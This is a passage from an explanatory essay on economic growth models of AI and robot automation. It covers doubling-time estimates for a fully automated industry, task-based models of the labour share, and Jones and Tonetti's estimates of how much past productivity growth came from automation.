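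The formula gives the long-run growth rate, which an economy with a 5% resource share would take a very long time to reach. Suppose it again invests 30% of its output and loses 10% of its capital each year. If output per unit of capital starts at 0.5, capital growth rises from 5% in the first year to about 10% after 50 years and between 14% and 15% after a century. If output per unit of capital starts at 2, growth slows from 50% to about 29% over 50 years. By then the economy would have about a hundred million times as much capital as at the start, so some other limit would surely have stopped its growth. For the first few decades, the productivity of machines matters far more than whether the exponent is exactly one.

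This reply assumes that TFP keeps growing and that the resource share stays at 5% however many machines there are. If machines and natural resources were gross complements, the share would rise towards 100%, and growth would then depend on technology that made resources go further. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of this kind is far off, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers.

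But they also note that studies often find an elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs that is well below one in the short run and higher over longer periods. An economy that doubled every year or two would have much less time to adapt, so the short-run figures might describe it better.

Land may not be the only fixed input. If some tasks still needed people, the income from those tasks would also count as part of f, as long as their share stayed constant.

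### How quickly could machines reproduce themselves?

The models do not determine how large A would be. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate it by asking how long a fully automated industry would take to double its stock of robots and other equipment. They assume today's physical technology, with cheap AI to control the machines, and call their work a rough research note.

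Their preferred method compares what American factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022 manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so A was about 0.48. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce equipment worth as much as the factories themselves.

This figure leaves out the time it takes to build factories and the cost of replacing human labour, but automated factories could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate of the doubling time with this method is roughly a year or less.

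Growth depends as much on the share of output the economy invests as on A. The next table applies the AK formula, assuming that 10% of capital wears out each year. An A of 0.5 is close to the figure for American manufacturing, and values of 1 and 2 correspond roughly to the gains that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI management.

| Part of output invested | A = 0.5 | A = 1 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
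| 18% | none | 8% | 26% |
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 110% |
| 100% | 40% | 90% | 190% |

Private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP, according to the second part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). At that rate and at today's factory productivity, machines alone could not sustain any growth. Explosive growth would need much more investment, much more productive machines, or some of both.

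Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under good direction, be twice as productive per hour, which would make its work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in about five months.

But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of its factory, which the owner normally recovers over many years. An industry that doubled every year would have to pay for new factories much sooner and build them unusually fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

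Another problem with this method is that it values a robot's work at human wages. That makes sense for the first robots, but wages could change greatly once robots were plentiful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that the number of robots could double within months, even if their growth were funded entirely from their own earnings. Outside investment could speed this up, at least until the market was saturated.

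### An estimate from the whole supply chain

An economy can double slowly even if robots pay for themselves quickly, because robots also need steel, electricity, buildings and machine tools. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accounts for this supply chain. He starts from official American tables of what 398 industries buy from one another, then adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything.

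The table shows the resulting doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| Assumption added | Equipment used as now | Factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Building takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

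In these calculations a robot costs $30,000 and pays for itself in about six weeks, yet the economy takes around a year to double. Making robots would account for only 1.4% of output, compared with about 17% for other machinery and nearly 20% for construction. Because that share is so small, the price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. If robots were ten times as expensive and replacing labour took ten times as much computing power, the doubling time would lengthen from 1.2 years to 2.1, with equipment used as it is now and before allowing for delays, depletion or consumption.

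The present economy could not grow this fast right away, because machinery is only about 1% of its output. Binder finds that even if industries invested as much as they could, energy production would take about four years after full automation to double, and about two more to double again.

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much. The estimates assume that producers keep their present methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets them choose methods suited to cheap labour, such as simpler equipment that wears out sooner. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months.

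Building delays become more important at such speeds. In a simple economy that reinvests everything and whose machines never wear out, a delay of τ years before new capital starts work reduces growth to:

g = A × e^(−gτ)

With a delay of one year, making machines ten times as productive (raising A from 1 to 10) only about triples continuously compounded growth, from 57% to 175% a year.

### Learning from experience

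Producing more robots could also make them cheaper, which would raise A. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) starts from a cost of about $100,000 for a humanoid robot and assumes that each doubling of production cuts that cost by 20%, as happened with solar power. After ten doublings the cost would be about $10,000.

Davidson and Hadshar apply the same idea to the growth of the whole robot stock. They guess that robots would double in number between one and five times before becoming twice as easy to make, which would double their growth rate. Suppose this takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds six years, so growth is hyperbolic.

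Physical limits would stop this well before six years had passed. Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction as a rough guide to the top speed. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar also extend the learning curve to 100 trillion humanoid robots on Earth, which gives doubling times from a few days to less than a second. The lower figure suggests that the curve cannot be extended that far. They also warn that other equipment, such as factories and power stations, may become cheaper more slowly than robots and hold back overall growth.

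### How strong is the evidence?

Davidson and Hadshar's estimates largely agree with Binder's, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their preferred method, and both calculations use official American data on the same kinds of factories. Both also assume that AI can run every stage of production without people. Davidson and Hadshar's own conclusions vary from about a year in their main text to "a few years" in the appendix.

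Binder says that averages over whole industries could also hide a bottleneck. Some readers of Binder's series suspect that chip-making is one, but Binder doubts it.

The growth of today's robot industry cannot settle how fast a fully automated economy would grow. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that annual production was doubling every six months. However, most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, and people still did most of the work to make them. Production of industrial robot arms, which do useful work in large numbers, was doubling only about every eight years.

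Denain and Rivière also looked at how fast factories responded to sudden wartime demand. American production of fighter planes was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War raised demand, and then almost tripled each year. Across the most comparable cases, annual growth multiples rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar jump in demand at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. This forecast leaves out robots that help build other robots, so it describes only the first years of an expansion.

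There are no data yet on what would happen if machines could replace every worker. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) projects robot numbers with a model of population growth, but it has to assume how robots built by other robots would multiply because no production data show this.

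## What happens when machines take over work one task at a time?

Machines that could do every job would change growth dramatically, but real machines have replaced people at some tasks and not others. Between 1920 and 1940, for example, the American telephone monopoly AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city. In each city, the number of telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade, but the company still needed people to lay cables and repair lines.

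### From capital and labour to tasks

Older growth models treat capital and labour as two inputs that firms can gradually substitute for each other, and they struggle to explain sudden automation. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that such a model can explain the recent fall in the American labour share only if capital and labour are much closer substitutes than economists generally believe.

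In a task-based model, output requires many tasks, each done by people or machines. A machine can be a perfect substitute for a person at one task and useless at another. Capital and labour can therefore be gross complements across the economy even when a new machine eliminates an entire occupation.

Technical progress can make workers more productive at a task, as a better drill does for a builder, or take the task away from them, as a drilling robot does. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the second outcome the displacement effect. In their framework, automation always lowers labour's share of income, and it can lower wages and employment even while it raises productivity.

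The economist Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), present a simple version in which tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas fashion. Workers do some tasks and machines do the others, which gives:

Y = T × K^α × L^(1−α)

T is TFP, as before. The exponent α, which was assumed in earlier models, is now the share of tasks that machines do, with each task weighted by its importance. If TFP grows at rate x, output per person grows in the long run at x/(1−α). This is the earlier formula for an economy with a fixed input, and here it means growth rises as machines take over more tasks.

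According to Zeira's model, two centuries of automation should have steadily raised both growth and capital's share of income. But neither rose much in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Economists have since tried to explain why, using models that also divide work into tasks.

### Baumol's cost disease

One explanation starts from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those whose productivity grows slowly tend to expand. A modern farmer grows many times as much food as one in 1900, but a teacher gives about as many lessons as one did then. Schools still have to pay teachers enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so lessons become more expensive relative to food, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

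It arises when tasks are gross complements. Extra food, for example, cannot make up for a lack of teaching. Once a task becomes plentiful, more of it adds little to output and its share of spending shrinks, as with capital in the first section's example.

Aghion and his co-authors use a model that combines automation with weak links. They give this name to the tasks that still need people, because output requires those tasks and the least productive ones limit total output.

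### Why automation makes labour more productive

Suppose output requires a very large number of equally important tasks, and machines can do a share b of them. At these tasks, one machine does the work of one person. As long as machines are plentiful, firms use them wherever they can, and workers do the rest.

Firms then spread K machines evenly over a share b of the tasks and L workers over the remaining 1−b. The amount of work that goes into each task is K/b for machines and L/(1−b) for people. Putting these amounts into the CES function gives:

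Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the terms in b turns this into the familiar function of capital and labour:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A = b^(−1/(1−σ)) and B = (1−b)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is also the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The technology terms A and B depend only on how many tasks machines can do. When σ is below one, automating more tasks raises B and lowers A, so it has the same effect on output as technology that makes workers more productive and machines less productive.

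The case of σ = 1/2 shows why. The formula then becomes:

1/Y = b²/K + (1−b)²/L

The last term measures how much the tasks that need people hold back output. If automation halves the number of these tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and only half as many tasks hold output back. The term therefore falls to a quarter, as it would if the number of workers had quadrupled.

The opposite happens for machines, because firms have to spread the same number of machines over more tasks. The table shows both effects in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 machines. Effective labour is BL and effective capital is AK.

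| Tasks machines can do | Effective labour | Effective capital | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | not used | 100 | 100% |
| 50% | 400 | 4,000 | 364 | 91% |
| 75% | 1,600 | 1,778 | 842 | 53% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 1,235 | 1,099 | 11% |

Output more than doubles between the second and third rows, although the economy has no more workers or machines. Labour was the scarce input, and automation lets workers concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do.

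The labour share falls for the same reason. When two inputs are gross complements, the one that becomes more plentiful loses income share, and automation in effect makes labour more plentiful. Pay rises up to the second-last row. Between the last two rows, total pay falls by almost three quarters while output rises by about 30%. Korinek and Suh find the same rise and fall in pay in a fuller model.

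The size of the gain from automation depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Halving the share of tasks that are not automated doubles effective labour if σ is zero, and multiplies it by 32 if σ is 0.8. If σ is above one, the effect on labour reverses, and automation makes capital more productive instead.

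### How automation can produce steady growth

The table holds the number of machines fixed. In a growing economy people build more of them, which lowers the capital share again because the machines' tasks become cheaper. At σ = 1/2, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is:

(b/(1−b))² × L/K

Automation raises the ratio and capital accumulation lowers it, so the labour share can stay stable if the two keep pace.

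If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the unautomated share shrinks to 0.99 of its previous size. Effective labour is multiplied by 1/0.99², which is growth of about 2% a year. Labour-augmenting technology has grown at close to this rate in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. As in Solow's model, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate as effective labour.

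Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy of this kind with 2% growth. The capital share starts at zero and rises towards about one third, even though machines end up doing almost every task. For σ = 1/2, their formula for the long-run capital share is (g + d)/s, where g is growth, d is depreciation and s is the saving rate. An economy that grows at 2%, saves 20% of output and loses 5% of its capital each year would have a capital share of 35% and a labour share of 65%.

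After 200 years at this pace, people would do only 13% of the tasks they started with, but effective labour would be about 56 times as large. Each task that machines took over would become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, as farming has done. Most income would still come from the few tasks left to people.

The economist Daniel Susskind describes a scenario he calls task encroachment, in which machines take over more and more tasks until labour's share of income falls to zero. In the simulation, machines take over almost every task, but labour's share stays near two thirds. The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation and on how poorly tasks substitute for each other. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure this substitutability.

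The simulation fits history only loosely. Nobody has directly counted all the tasks in an economy, so the 1% rate is chosen to match observed growth. The labour share also settles only when machines do most of the work. In the numerical example, the capital share is only about 9% when machines do half the tasks, compared with 35% in the end.

### Better machines as a counterweight

The simulation also leaves out improvements to machines at tasks they already do. Farmers replaced the plough horse with the tractor, then bought better tractors and combine harvesters. If capital and labour are gross complements, better machines lower the capital share, just as more machines do.

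Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 chapter, and Liu use this offsetting effect in a 2024 model. Automating more tasks spreads capital more thinly and raises its share of income. Better machines make up for the thinner spread and bring the share back down. At σ = 1/2, if machines go from doing 50% of tasks to 75%, they must become 2.25 times as productive for the two effects to cancel. Trammell and Korinek point out that effective capital per machine can then stay constant throughout the process of automation, not only when it is nearly complete.

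This allows steady growth and a stable labour share at any stage of automation, which fits the last two centuries better. But it requires the two kinds of progress to stay in balance. Aghion and his co-authors at first found such a balance implausible, but they cite a model by Grossman and colleagues in which something similar results from people choosing what is best for them.

Without that balance, they find that growth or the capital share tends to rise over time, and sometimes both do. In one of their simulations TFP grows by 2% a year and automation advances at just the speed that keeps the capital share constant. Growth in that economy accelerates for 150 years, because growth equals:

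x + b × (growth of capital)

Each newly automated task raises b, so capital accumulation adds more to output. A stable labour share therefore doesn't guarantee that growth will stay steady.

Another simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years without any. It produces periods with a high capital share and slow growth, somewhat like the United States in recent years. The model can fit many histories, which makes it hard to test with data on growth and income shares alone.

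### New tasks for people

The list of tasks is fixed in these models, but in the real economy it has grown. People once worked mainly on farms, and now they also design software, run clinical trials and plan conferences. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that such new tasks restore the demand for labour that automation removes.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and machines do 50 of them. If machines take over another 10 while inventors create 20 new tasks that need people, machines then do 60 of 120 tasks, which is still half. In Zeira's model, α would stay constant, and so would the labour share and the growth rate.

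*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) offers a reason why inventors might create new tasks for people fast enough to offset automation. When automation displaces workers, it lowers the cost of producing with labour. This makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable, so the economy tends to return to balance. In the same model, however, if capital is cheap enough relative to labour, automating every task becomes profitable and the balance disappears.

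*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures new kinds of work by comparing successive editions of an index that US Census staff use to classify the jobs people report. The index lists about 30,000 job titles, and staff add a new one when enough people report it. They added fingernail technicians and artificial intelligence specialists in 2000, sommeliers in 2010 and cybersecurity analysts in 2018. The researchers estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles had been added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

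They also used the text of American patents to study where new work comes from. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled a description of what workers do in an occupation. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning technology that makes an occupation's output better or more varied, if it resembled the titles in an occupation, which indicate what the occupation produces. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians.

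Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new titles, and their employment grew. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment. To check whether innovation was the cause, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern. New work also appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to Chinese imports, so its creation depends on demand as well as technology.

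The results support the idea that new tasks offset automation, but automation does not seem to produce the offset by itself. The balance may also have worsened since 1980, because the effect of automation on labour demand has grown stronger while that of augmentation has not, though the researchers warn that their patent measures are too coarse to settle this. Before 1980, many of the new jobs were in middle-paid factory and office work, but since then most have been in well-paid professions or low-paid services.

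The 60% estimate is approximate. The census does not publish the number of workers in each detailed title, so the researchers assumed that if a tenth of an occupation's titles were new, a tenth of its workers held them. In complete records from 1940, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one.

Autor and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for recent years by using job descriptions that individual workers wrote on census surveys. They found that new work went disproportionately to younger and better-educated people, and that it paid more than older work in the same detailed occupation and industry. The pay premium was largest for the newest job titles and shrank as more people acquired the necessary skills. In this account, new work supports labour's income because it needs expertise that few people yet have.

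### Could machines do the new tasks too?

A new job title may not reflect a new human ability. Trammell and Korinek suggest that most modern office professions could count as specialised descendants of the scribe or the philosopher. They still think that new tasks make full automation more distant than it looks from lists of today's work. Measuring progress by the share of existing tasks that AI can do leaves out tasks that do not exist yet.

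One reply to the argument from new tasks is that people have a finite set of mental and physical capabilities. If machines could match all of them, machines could also do any new task that people could, and inventing more tasks would no longer protect the labour share.

This reply seems right about ability, and it weakens the historical evidence. New tasks usually began as human work between 1940 and 2018 because no machine could learn a new occupation as people do. A machine that could learn a new task and pass the skill to millions of copies would also end the shortage of expertise that makes new work well paid. The reply does not cover tasks for which customers want a person, such as sport or religious services, and it gives no date by which machines will match every human ability.

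### When steady growth would end

Automation resembles labour-augmenting technology only while labour is the scarce input. Trammell and Korinek express this as a condition:

K/b ≥ L/(1−b)

Firms use machines for every task that machines can do only if there is at least as much capital for each of those tasks as labour for each remaining task. In the economy with 100 workers and 1,000 machines, this holds until machines can do about 91% of tasks. Output is then 1,100, and an extra worker and an extra machine each add one unit, so capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin. Making machines capable of more tasks adds nothing further, because firms have too few machines to use on them.

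The economy can reach this point in two ways. Machines may become able to do every task, so that adding more machines would never make labour scarce again. Or automation may outpace capital accumulation, with machines becoming able to do new tasks faster than firms can build more machines. Increasing the number of machines from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise the limit from 91% of tasks to 99%. If automation permanently outpaces capital accumulation, the economy grows as in the AK model.

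Fast automation can push the labour share towards zero even before the condition fails, a point Aghion and his co-authors credit to Pascual Restrepo. The next table applies their formula to an economy with σ = 1/2 between tasks, a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%. A machine can produce at most its own value in output each year.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Long-run labour share |
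|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 65% |
| 2% | 4.1% | 54% |
| 4% | 8.5% | 32% |
| 6% | 13.2% | 9% |
| 7% or more | 15% | 0% |

At low rates of automation, growth depends on how fast automation relieves the shortage of labour. At about 7%, effective labour grows faster than capital can, so capital becomes the scarce input. Growth then cannot exceed 15%, the fastest rate at which machines can accumulate, and faster automation no longer raises it in the long run. Above about 13%, the number of workers per remaining task also grows faster than the stock of machines, and Trammell and Korinek's condition eventually fails.

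The shift between the regimes is therefore gradual in this model. If the share of work that needs people shrank by 4% a year instead of 1%, growth would quadruple and the labour share would halve while people still had essential work to do. New tasks for people would slow the change because they add to the share of work that needs people.

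## How much would the tasks that still need people hold growth back?

When tasks are gross complements, the ones that still need people limit output no matter how well machines do the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates this with computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people worked with in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

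The idea of weak links owes much to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, also published in 1993. The theory is named after the type of rubber seal that failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although almost everything else on board worked.

Jones thinks AI will probably transform the economy, but slowly. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during America's 150 years of steady 2% growth, and none raised the long-run rate. They may only have kept growth from slowing, and AI could do the same. But Jones thinks growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually removed nearly all the weak links. The harm from AI could come sooner than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

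Jones finished the essay before the AI company Anthropic approached him about a job. He has worked there since the end of June 2026, on leave from Stanford University.

The numbers in this argument come from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), and they have changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti issued the newest version in November 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Their results cited here come from the 29 March draft unless another month is given.

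### What if AI made some tasks free?

Suppose AI could do a group of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. The gain in output would depend on s, the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If today's output is one, the CES function becomes:

Y = [s × M^ρ + (1−s) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

M is the amount of work done in the tasks that AI takes over and H is the amount done in all the others. Both start at one. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so M^ρ shrinks towards zero as M grows without limit. If H stays at one, only (1−s)^(1/ρ) remains. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1−σ), output becomes:

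Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If a small group of tasks could be done without limit, GDP would rise by roughly s × σ/(1−σ), where s is the tasks' share of GDP and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, the gain equals s. Software now accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so an unlimited free supply of it would make the country about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that a person could do remotely with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. The table shows the increase in output for both cases and for a larger cognitive share.

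| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work (half of GDP) | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3 and give a gain of 18% from cognitive work at that value, slightly less than the formula gives. Jones's essay appears to use a lower elasticity and a larger share. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published the essay, reports on the blog Conversable Economist that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs in one of Jones's examples and that replacing it raises GDP by 19%. With that share, the formula gives the same gain at σ = 0.2.

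The gains are small at low elasticities because people want the outputs of different tasks together. Free legal advice and free architectural drawings would help someone who wants a house, but builders would still have to put it up.

### Could cognitive AI change growth without robots?

Each of these gains happens only once. If AI took over cognitive work over ten years, a total gain of 19% would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, and a gain of 50% would add about four. At σ = 0.75, growth during the decade would be 13% a year or more. In every case the boost would then end, because tasks that are already free offer no further gains.

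The calculation probably understates the gain, because it keeps H at one even though AI would free millions of cognitive workers for other work. Suppose cognitive workers, manual workers and capital each receive a third of GDP, and all the cognitive workers move into manual tasks, which doubles the labour available there. Output then rises by 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3, and by 100% instead of 50% at σ = 0.5. These higher figures are generous, since they assume that a former accountant can wire a building or nurse a patient as well as the people who do those jobs now. Retraining would also take years.

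So cognitive AI without robots could make a country considerably richer and might bring a decade of very fast growth, but if σ is below one, it couldn't permanently change the growth regime by itself. Growth after the transition would depend on how fast the remaining physical tasks improved. AI could speed this up by inventing better equipment, including robots to take over those tasks.

Without such help, growth could even end up slower than today, because past growth relied on machines spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much it relied on this.

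### What automation has contributed since 1950

Their main data cover the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023. They also study agriculture from 1950 to 2021 and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software.

Their model is a task-based one in which machines and people both improve, at rates that can differ from task to task. One of its results seems odd at first. When a machine takes over a task, productivity does not rise at that moment. Firms switch as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, and at that point the task costs the same either way. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker would have improved much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti express this as:

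TFP growth = p + (capital share) × q

Here p is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources, such as higher quality. The second term is the extra growth from using machines, where q is how much faster machines improve than people.

To separate p from q, Jones and Tonetti need to know how many tasks machines took over each year, which no statistical agency records. They used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate this. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far firms had automated each one at intervals of about a decade.

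By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In an average year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks still left to people.

Effective labour per worker grew by 2.3% a year. Automation at a rate of 1.7% concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which accounts for 1.7/(1−0.3), or about 2.4 points, when σ = 0.3. This leaves p at about −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must have supplied around 1.3 points. Capital received 35% of income on average, so machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

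The official figures already take out the effect of more schooling, so p can be near zero even if education has made people more productive. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a college graduate today, working without a computer, would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines improve as fast as they really did, but firms can use them only for the tasks that machines were already doing. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, when in reality it rose to 42%. As that share shrinks, better machines add less to growth. In this scenario, TFP growth would have been 87% lower.

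The result varies widely with σ and between industries. The table shows the percentage of TFP growth that would have disappeared if automation had stopped in the year given. All figures are lower bounds.

| Sector | Automation stops in | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 57 | 87 | 134 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48 | 57 | 74 |
| Software | 1987 | 25 | 50 | 95 |
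| Retail trade | 1987 | 37 | 50 | 73 |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22 | 28 | 39 |
| Computers | 1987 | 14 | 20 | 30 |

A figure above 100 means productivity would have fallen. The four industries with a later starting date lose less, partly because the damage had less time to build up.

### How far can the measurement be trusted?

The 87% figure depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti also tested what happens if that estimate is twice the true speed. The lead of machines over people in private business then drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case.

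In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Their published instructions also show signs of haste. The instructions for the motor vehicle industry tell the model to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agricultural version.

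Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms first automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long division, so long division takes people a lot of time and was automated early. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these data.

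The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. If tasks are gross complements and machines improve faster than people, a fixed set of automated tasks matters less and less, and growth can continue only if the set expands. The January draft concluded that stopping that expansion in 1950 would have removed essentially all later TFP growth. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, which summarises a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

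### Two simulations of the future

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research.

In one simulation, AI continues the past trend, with machines' productivity growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy automates like the computer industry, where the difference was 9.5 points a year.

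| | Past patterns continue | Everything automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones showed growth in the faster case reaching 13%, rather than nearly 10% as before. He called this case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

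Both simulations begin in 2020. The faster one starts with growth at about twice the long-run American average, so its dates assume a speed-up that should already have been under way for years. The safer reading is that even an economy that automated everything as quickly as computer-making has been automated would need about 40 years to reach explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in a single number, Φ. When Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at:

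g = Φn / (1−Φ)

Here n is population growth, assumed to be 1% a year. When Φ is above one, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite. Φ is about 2 in the computer-like economy and 0.95 in the other.

A Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, far faster than usual. The simulation shows little of this by 2075 because an economy with Φ just below one approaches its long-run rate extremely slowly. The value is also very close to the border between the two regimes. If Φ were 0.9, long-run growth would be 9%, and if it were 1.05, growth would explode. The loop was strong enough for an explosion in the January draft but not in the March draft. Yet the path for the next few decades barely changed, with income in 2060 19% above trend in one draft and 13% in the other. The simulations are therefore more informative about the next half-century than about what follows it.

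### What happens to the last few tasks

The distant future in this model depends on whether people keep any tasks at all. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases.

If machines can never do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In their simulation, these tasks make up 3% of the total but come to absorb nearly all income, so the labour share rises towards 100%. The economy would still be far richer than today's. With σ = 0.3, output would be 3.6 times as high if machines could do 95% of tasks in unlimited quantities, even if nobody moved to the remaining tasks.

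If machines can do every task, output becomes proportional to capital, as in the AK model. Since the machines also keep improving, the growth rate rises without limit and labour's share of income falls to zero.

In the intermediate case, machines take over an ever larger share of tasks but never all of them. The capital share settles at about 36%. Growth can still accelerate because workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour.

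If past patterns continue, incomes in the three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Today's data cannot show which case applies, because the cases differ only in how well machines will do the tasks they currently do worst.

### Is the elasticity really so low?

In Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ from about 1 to 1.3, which turns slow growth into an eventual explosion. Lowering σ to 0.2 reduces Φ to about 0.9.

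Their case for an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks rests partly on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. They cite a review of many studies, which puts the latter at 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between capital and labour should be higher than the elasticity between tasks, because firms also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. Capital-labour estimates of up to 0.7 are therefore compatible with a task elasticity of 0.3, but also with one that is considerably higher or lower.

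Their other evidence is the share of private business output that goes to computers as income. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. A falling share for an increasingly abundant input implies that σ is below one.

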